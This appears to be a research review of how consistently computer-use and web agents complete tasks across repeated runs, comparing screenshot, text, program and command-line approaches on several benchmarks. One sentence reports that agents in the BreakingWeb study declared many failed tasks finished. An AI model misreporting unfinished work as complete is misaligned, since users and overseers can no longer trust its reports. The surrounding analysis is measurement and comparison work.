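
The researchers corrected 25 of the rewritten instructions by hand, 20 because they made the task impossible and 5 because they made it too easy. In one, GPT-5 had turned a request to brighten an image into a request to darken it, because the grading function had a confusing name. In another, it had included the web address that the agent was supposed to find.

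The explanations given with the retries had the same advantage. One user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off dimming, but the script checked a different setting, the time before the computer counts as inactive. The feedback named that setting and the value it needed. Claude then passed, although its first attempt had arguably done what the user wanted.

Kimi gained almost 14 points of pass^3 from a bare message that its attempt had failed and a chance to try again, far more than from a clearer instruction. This supports the researchers who emphasize verification, provided that somebody can supply an accurate check. Here, even the bare message relied on the grading script. The agents in BreakingWeb couldn't supply an accurate check themselves, since they declared so many failed tasks finished.

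An agent could get some of the benefit of clarification by asking the user which font setting to change. The experiments give a rough upper limit on how much such questions could help, because a real user wouldn't know what a grading script checks.

### Different strategies on different runs

Clear instructions still leave more than one way to do a task. An agent can add a formula to a column by typing it into every row or by filling all the rows at once, and typing it into every row creates many more chances for error.

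Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether varying strategies cause inconsistent results by having agents learn from their own earlier runs. The researchers first ran each task several times with the clarified instructions. A model then compared the successful runs with the failed ones and wrote a plan, along with up to ten things to do and ten to avoid. The agent received this advice for its next set of runs, and the researchers used the new results to revise the advice and test the agent again.

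| Setting | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified instructions only | 0.681, 0.576 | 0.731, 0.673 | 0.555, 0.382 |
| Plan from earlier runs | 0.710, 0.618 | 0.713, 0.632 | 0.567, 0.435 |
| Revised plan | 0.725, 0.651 | 0.730, 0.662 | 0.563, 0.424 |

Each cell again shows average success, then success in all three runs (pass^3). With the revised plans, GPT-5's average rose by 4.4 points and its pass^3 by 7.5. Kimi's average hardly changed, but its pass^3 rose by 4.2 points. Both agents became more consistent, which is the study's best evidence that varying strategies cause varying results. After the first round, Kimi had a net gain of 19 tasks completed in all three runs, and after the second, GPT-5 had a gain of 27. Both gains are statistically significant.

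The number of tasks Claude completed dependably fell by 15 at first, a significant drop, and then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that the advice was incomplete. Claude often works by running code, but the model that compared the runs looked at what had changed between screenshots, so it could easily miss a change to a file that never appeared on the screen.

These plans had an advantage over the numbered list that the smaller models reused, because they came from runs that had already been through the whole task and because the researchers used the grading script to tell the model that wrote them which runs had succeeded. The agent also attempted the same task from the same starting state. A company could do something similar for a report it produces every week, but not for a request it has never handled before.

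*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lines up successful and failed web runs of the same task and finds the last state they share before they diverge. For most agents, the first wrong step after that state was usually opening the wrong item's page. This mistake made up 33% to 79% of first wrong steps, depending on the agent. A program that checked the item's name before continuing might catch many of these mistakes.

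*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 51% of 1,294 successful runs contained at least one deviation or loop. An agent that succeeds only after recovering from a mistake may not recover next time.

In longer tasks, a bad early choice can affect more of the steps that follow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same employee grievance in business software and received very different scores. It attributes the differences to how each choice in a long workflow limits the later ones.

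### Are newer models more consistent?

GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent on OSWorld than the agents in the April study. Aggarwal and colleagues found that, at the ordinary speed, it fully completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the five, and six in none. It therefore completed 88% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 84% every time (pass^5), a gap of only 4 points, even though it used its low effort setting.

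A strong enough model can change its strategy from run to run and still succeed. When the task was to clean up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet, Astra succeeded in all five runs but took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, it entered separate formulas in successive rows. In the shortest, it selected all the rows and filled them with one formula.

But these tasks were short, averaging about six batches of actions, and the researchers had removed tasks that depend on the internet, where pages change between runs. When the benchmark doesn't change, even replaying recorded actions without checking the screen can repeat a successful run.

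Astra was less consistent on harder work. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave it three attempts at each visual software engineering task. On web projects, it completed 75.0% of the tasks at least once and 61.1% every time. On games, the figures were 62.1% and 34.5%, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for more than a quarter of the game tasks.

Repeating a task more times exposes more failures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted business workflows in which each action changes stored records. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in twenty runs was 91%, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all twenty was 31%.

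The best model can also depend on whether somebody checks the results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on nine. Someone who can test several attempts would do better with Opus, while someone who will accept the first result would probably prefer Astra.

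An average score can hide variation between runs. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most from run to run, yet its overall score was the most stable because the gains and losses cancelled out. Guan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini's pass rate stayed exactly the same while 17.3% of its tasks changed result.

### Princeton's comparison over two years of models

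*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of consistency, but it covers agents that mostly use software tools instead of a screen. It tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research questions that need web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where its provider allowed that setting.

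They measure how consistently a task succeeds or fails as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

Accuracy rose steadily across two years of models, but overall reliability, which also includes robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. An earlier version of the consistency formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were, but correcting it did not change the conclusion.

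The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

Part of that pattern comes from the formula, because an agent that fails almost everything is very consistent. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and has a consistency of 0.85. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has a consistency of only 0.55. High consistency is therefore of little use unless the success rate is also high.

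Princeton's results don't conflict with Astra's near-perfect consistency on OSWorld, because GAIA questions are open-ended and often require searching the live web, and the newest models in the Princeton study are older than Astra. These results and those on games and business workflows suggest that models have become dependable on short, familiar desktop tasks sooner than on long or open-ended ones.

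### Testing how much variation code removes

None of these studies compares a step-by-step agent with a program that the same model wrote and then reused. The closest evidence comes from systems that save a successful run and replay it. *SkillDroid* (2026) stores the actions from successful phone tasks and replays them without a model, and these replays succeeded in all 79 rounds of its test. But the stored actions came from runs that had already worked, so the test doesn't show how often a newly written program would succeed.

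Replaying a stored program can also give different results from run to run. Li examined stored programs that ran to their last step without completing the task, and repeated each test five times. A spreadsheet formula program failed this way in all five repetitions, a chart program in four, and a browser history program in two. The actions were already in the program, so the variation probably came from the state of the computer or from how the system selected and replayed the programs.

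If a model writes a new program for every run, as NOVA's planner did, much of the variation simply moves to the writing stage.

A little arithmetic separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose a model writes many programs for one task, program j succeeds with probability pⱼ, and the average of these probabilities is p. The variance of a single run's result is then

p(1 − p) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ

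The first term on the right is the variation that remains when one program runs repeatedly. The second comes from differences between programs, and it disappears when a developer reuses one program. If every program works half the time, reusing one removes none of the variation. Reusing one removes all of it if half of the programs always work and half never do, but there's a 50% chance of choosing a program that always fails.

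Researchers could measure both terms by giving the same model 100 tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | What stays the same between runs | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step agent | The request only | 50 |
| Step-by-step agent with a written plan | One of ten plans, each used five times | 50 |
| Program code | One of ten programs, each used five times | 50 |

The step-by-step agent, the plans and the programs would need the same information about the page and the same model to find targets on the screen. Half of the runs should include small visual changes and loading delays. If each run cost $0.72, as Agent S3 did with GPT-5, the 15,000 runs would cost about $10,800.

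Researchers could measure what the code itself contributes by comparing repeated runs of one program with repeated runs of one written plan. To measure the benefit of not rewriting the program, they could compare its repeated runs with single runs of different programs. They would also have to report average success, because a program that always fails would otherwise look reliable.

The results for deterministic models suggest that code won't remove all of the variation. On at least 12% to 19% of tasks, those models still succeeded on some runs and failed on others, even though random word choice played no part. A program that relies on a model to find each button would still be affected by small differences on the screen. One that finds buttons through the DOM should be affected less, but it could still click before the page is ready.

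## Whether the gains come from the plan or from reading the page as text

Systems that move control into code usually also change what the agent reads. ActionEngine's programs, for example, find buttons through the DOM and read tables as text. If ActionEngine completes more tasks than a screenshot-reading agent, the reason could be the program, the text or both. The difference matters to anyone paying for such a system, because giving an ordinary step-by-step agent the text of a page takes much less work than mapping a whole site and generating programs for it.

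The table sorts the main systems by what they read and by what decides the next step.

| What the agent reads | A model decides each step | A program decides the order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly screenshots | UI-TARS without a plan, ComponentBench's pixel mode, BreakingWeb's screenshot-only agents | NOVA, COBRA |
| Mainly structured text | AgentOccam, Claude Code on WebArena, BreakingWeb's text-reading agents | ActionEngine, and Webwright in part |

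A fair comparison would use two systems in the same row to test the effect of the program, or two in the same column to test the effect of reading the page as text. Many published comparisons, including the one between Webwright and screenshot agents, change both at once.

Programs that work through screenshots are the least tested combination. NOVA comes closest, but its planner never sees the software, so its low scores may come from that rather than from following a program. None of these systems is the visual equivalent of ActionEngine, in which a model that already knows the software well would write a program to operate it through screenshots.

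### Splitting ActionEngine's lead

In the WebArena test that ran all three agents on Claude Opus 4.6, ActionEngine led AgentOccam by 34.4 points. Claude Code, the step-by-step agent with direct access to the DOM, scored 82.7%, which divides the lead into two parts:

91.2 − 56.8 = (82.7 − 56.8) + (91.2 − 82.7) = 25.9 + 8.5

Zhong and colleagues describe AgentOccam as using "vision-based observations". If that is correct, about three quarters of the lead would be the gap between a screenshot agent and a text-reading one, and only a quarter would be the gap between step-by-step control and a program.

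But *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses only text. It receives a condensed version of the page's accessibility tree, with duplicate labels merged and tables rewritten in a simpler format. Unless Zhong and colleagues changed the agent, both step-by-step agents in their test read text, so the 25.9 points are not evidence about screenshots.

Two text-reading agents can differ by that much. Yang and colleagues started from WebArena's standard agent, which completed 16.5% of 812 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo. They removed actions the model often misused, such as hovering and pressing shortcut keys. They gave it the whole page so it didn't have to scroll, shortened the text, and kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages. They also let the agent start and abandon subplans. Success rose to 43.1%, a gain of 26.6 points with the same model and no screenshots.

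Some of these choices may now hold the agent back, since a newer model can probably hover over a menu without getting lost. The results for each site suggest something of the kind:

| Site | AgentOccam, GPT-4 Turbo | AgentOccam, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | ActionEngine, first map | ActionEngine, refined map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 61.3% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Shop | 40.6% | 42.7% | 79.7% | 80.7% | 87.0% |
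| Shop administration | 45.6% | 58.4% | 74.2% | 74.0% | 95.3% |
| GitLab | 37.8% | 58.3% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 89.0% |

On the shop, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with a far stronger model raised AgentOccam's success by only 2.1 points, while Claude Code completed almost twice as many tasks with that stronger model. AgentOccam was also oddly slow. The two step-by-step agents averaged between 7 and 16 model calls per task, depending on the site, so AgentOccam's average of 787 seconds per task means at least 49 seconds per call, compared with at most about 12 for Claude Code. AgentOccam's harness probably had a problem that had little to do with how it read the page.

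The remaining 8.5 points are a better measure of programmed control, because ActionEngine and Claude Code both read text. About 70% of that lead came from the shop administration site, where ActionEngine had no lead until Zhong and colleagues refined its map. The two systems tied on GitLab.

The refinements there fixed commands that failed to open certain menus, added pauses while tables reloaded, and added notes on how the site behaves, for example that saving a product leaves the user on the editing page. A step-by-step agent could use the same pauses and notes. Some of the 8.5 points therefore probably come from knowing the site and would remain if a model chose each step.

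The program also read the text more precisely. In one task, the agents had to add up refunds for orders canceled in 2022. Claude Code read page descriptions of about 2,000 lines that mixed table rows with menus and headings, and matched some values to the wrong rows. ActionEngine read the date, status and total columns separately and joined them in code. It's hard to say whether this advantage came from the plan or from the reading, since the program handled both.

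### The same page in different kinds of text

Even "reading the page as text" can mean several things. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) varied only the description of the page, keeping the agent and tasks the same. It used 330 business software tasks of up to 15 steps each from the WorkArena benchmark. The agent always chose an element by its identifier, so it never had to produce coordinates.

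| Model | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | Can't read images | 27.6% |

Switching from the accessibility tree to HTML raised GPT-5.1's score by 17.5 points, about twice ActionEngine's lead over Claude Code. GPT-5.1 had no plan written in advance with either format. Around 4 of those points came from how the text was formatted, because GPT-5.1 also did better when the accessibility tree used HTML-like tags.

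The HTML was more than eight times as long as the tree, and weaker models did worse with it. With the HTML, gpt-oss-20b tried to use elements that didn't exist much more often. The result of a comparison between text and screenshots could therefore depend on which text the researchers chose and which model read it.

Some of the useful text in the HTML was visual information, such as layout rules that show which element lies on top of another. With HTML, the stronger models made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. Enomoto and colleagues think the models worked out the overlaps from those rules.

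They didn't test screenshots alone. The best evidence for that comparison comes from ComponentBench and BreakingWeb. In ComponentBench, all six models did better with Browser-Use than with pixels. In BreakingWeb, screenshot-only agents scored 21 to 51 points below text-reading agents that ran the same model on a different harness. In both, a model kept choosing the actions as the page changed, so giving an agent the page's structure can produce large gains without a fixed plan.

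One likely reason is scrolling. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that a screenshot agent may have to scroll before it can choose a button that a DOM-reading agent has already seen. The screenshot agent also has to realize that there is something to scroll to.

### Eight identical calls

*Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, by the software company Reflex, describes a small test in which an agent didn't realize this. The agent worked in an admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. It had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the most recent pending order as delivered.

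Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet, received the same instructions. One used screenshots and clicks, while the other used an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that software offers to other programs, and read the results as text. The API agent completed the task. The screenshot agent found one of the four pending reviews, accepted it and moved on without looking for the other three, which were further down the page.

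Reflex then gave the screenshot agent a 14-step walkthrough that named the menus, tabs and fields to use. With this help it completed the task, but the cost varied widely:

| Measure | Screenshots with a walkthrough, three runs | API without a walkthrough, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 43 to 68 | 8 every time |
| Average time | About 17 minutes | About 20 seconds |
| Input tokens | 407,000 to 751,000 | About 12,150, varying by 27 |

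The API agent had no plan but was more consistent than the screenshot agent, which had a detailed one. The API agent chose its calls one at a time and made the same eight in every run, while the screenshot agent's longest run used almost twice as many tokens as its shortest. On this task, a clear description of the data improved consistency more than a written plan.

The API also gave the agent better actions. A function that updates an order replaces a series of clicks, so the eight calls are not directly comparable with the 43 screen steps. The screenshot agent may have had some text too, because it ran on browser-use, the library that supplied page text to BreakingWeb's text-reading agents.

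The test covers a single task, with three runs of one agent and five of the other, far too few to estimate how often either would fail. Reflex also sells a tool that generates APIs like the one in the test, though it has published the code, so others can repeat the experiment. For now, the test illustrates well how a screenshot agent can miss data, but it is poor evidence that the 45-fold difference in cost would hold on other software.

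### Screens against command lines

A larger comparison initially found the opposite. For *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Some agents saw only screenshots and could only click, type and scroll, while others typed commands in a command-line interface (CLI) and read the output as text. Both kinds received the same instructions and starting files, and a script checked their final results in the same way. The command-line agents had to use a fixed set of commands for each program and weren't allowed to edit the files directly.

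| Model | Screenshots and clicks | Commands and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

With the same model, agents using screenshots scored 24 to 35 points higher than agents using the command line, mainly because the commands didn't cover everything the tasks required. Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the grading scripts checked. They reviewed 80 failed command-line runs and attributed 93.8% of the failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as described.

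They then repaired the commands, using the grading scripts to find what was missing. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best screenshot agent's. That figure is an upper limit, because people writing commands for real users wouldn't know exactly how future tasks will be graded. Even so, text can clearly be better or worse than a screenshot, depending on what it leaves out.

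The results also depended on the task. Every command-line agent could build a four-page diagram by creating the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while the screenshot agents ran out of steps partway through. But the screenshot agents successfully used the visible menus to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in the sound editor Audacity, while the command-line agents had no reliable way to save the labels in the project.

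Zhou and colleagues also tested a written plan by itself. They gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks, with the menu paths, the dialogs to confirm and the order of actions, while it still worked from screenshots. Success rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task, and the average time fell by about a fifth.

Reflex's walkthrough made a much bigger difference because its agent didn't know there were more reviews to find. In the larger test, the agents evidently had most of their trouble carrying out the steps. Neither test used a program to enforce the instructions, so a coded plan might have helped more.

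### Phone agents that never see the screen

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Android phones. Its command-line agents sent commands to the phone from a terminal and saw only the text that came back, with no screenshots or accessibility tree. To delete a video, for instance, the agent listed the files, removed the right one and listed them again. The screen-based agent took seven steps to do the same through the Files app.

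| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | 45 tasks chosen to suit commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, commands only | 71.8% | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, screen only | 69.3% | 43.2% | 33.3% |

GUI-Owl was the best screen-based agent that Gu and colleagues could run. Other researchers have reported 77.6% on AndroidWorld for a screen-based agent, above every command-line result. The command-line side also had the advantage of one of the strongest commercial models available at the time, while GUI-Owl has 32 billion parameters. Without a test of the same model using commands and using the screen, the small command-line lead on AndroidWorld doesn't show that commands are better.

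The gap on the last set of tasks is much larger, but Gu and colleagues wrote those tasks to cover requests that are hard to carry out through a phone screen. One task is to find the three largest categories of spending this month. A command-line agent can do this with a database query, while a screen-based agent has to scroll through the expenses and add them up.

This example also shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A database query returns text, but it is also a small program that filters, groups and adds up every row without calling a model. An agent that sends such a query still chooses its actions step by step, but code now runs the kind of loop that agents get wrong.

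### Coding agents on newer models

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that use more recent models on 300 tasks across 20 web applications, including versions of email, accounting, travel and video sites. The agents are a standard step-by-step agent called GenericAgent and three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode.

| Agent | Model | Success |
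|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% |

The top scores come from newer models than any that GenericAgent used. The two rows for Gemini 3.1 Pro are a better comparison, and they still differ by 18.7 points.

The coding agents also worked step by step, reading the page's accessibility tree and choosing one browser action after another, so their advantage doesn't show that code beats step-by-step control. OpenCode with Kimi ran only 43 terminal commands across all 300 tasks, so writing code can't account for most of its success. GenericAgent received the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot with numbered marks, so comparing it with the coding agents doesn't isolate the effect of reading text instead of screenshots.

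The coding agents had more convenient tools. They could search a page for a phrase, fill in a whole form with one action, and look at the page again without using one of their 50 steps. Among GenericAgent's failed runs with eight models, 52.2% reached the step limit, compared with 14.5% for the coding agents. Kerboua and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to either the model or the harness alone.

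The coding agents also rarely chose to view the page as an image. Claude Code took 76 screenshots in 300 tasks, and OpenCode with Gemini took eight. They may have missed some visual details, but text was evidently enough for most of the work.

### An experiment with all four combinations

Researchers could separate the two effects by building all four combinations from the table around one model. Let a and b be the success rates of step-by-step agents that read screenshots and text, and let c and d be the rates when a program controls the order of steps, again with screenshots and text. Then:

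- The benefit of text is b − a for step-by-step agents and d − c for programs.
- The benefit of a program is c − a with screenshots and d − b with text.

If the two benefits are independent, c − a should be about the same as d − b. If programs help only when they can find elements reliably, d − b will be large and c − a close to zero. In that case, ActionEngine's gain couldn't be divided between the plan and the text, because neither would produce it alone.

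The existing studies suggest that researchers should give all four agents the same map of the site and the same notes about how it behaves, since ActionEngine's lead depended so heavily on these. All four should act through ordinary clicks and typing, without API functions that do several things at once. They should also have the same checks after each action and the same opportunities to recover. In the screenshot versions, the program would use a model to find each button, much as NOVA does, but the model writing the program would have explored the software first.

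The text should initially cover only what is visible on the screen. Another pair of agents could receive the whole page, to show how much of the benefit comes from not having to scroll. The data and layout should change between runs so that a recorded series of clicks wouldn't work.

With 300 tasks and one run of each, the difference between two agents would have a standard error of up to about 4 points, which is barely small enough to detect an effect of 8.5 points. Running each task several times would be better, and would also show whether text or programs make the results more consistent.

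Researchers could start from OS-Omni, which Shen and colleagues built to run the same tasks with screenshots, the accessibility tree or both. They would still have to add the two programmed agents.

### When the text is missing

A strong practical argument for screenshots is that many programs don't provide good text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many commercial websites have incomplete accessibility information because their developers never did the extra work, and it recommends combining the accessibility tree with screenshots. Poor text also caused errors in the ActionEngine test, where Claude Code confused controls labeled with automatically generated codes instead of words.

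Some information is inherently visual. Gu and colleagues made several attempts to write a command-line solution for each task in their two phone benchmarks, and failed on 13 of 116 tasks in one and 16 of 117 in the other. Some of these tasks involved copying a receipt from a photo or drawing freehand. Others needed a value that appeared only inside an app, such as the total in a shopping cart.

Text-based tools can also make an action harder even when they describe the page well, as the dragging tasks in ComponentBench showed.

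Reflex itself recommends screenshot agents for software that a company doesn't control. A business can add an API to its own admin panel, but it usually can't add one to a supplier's ordering site or a program that nobody has updated in 15 years.
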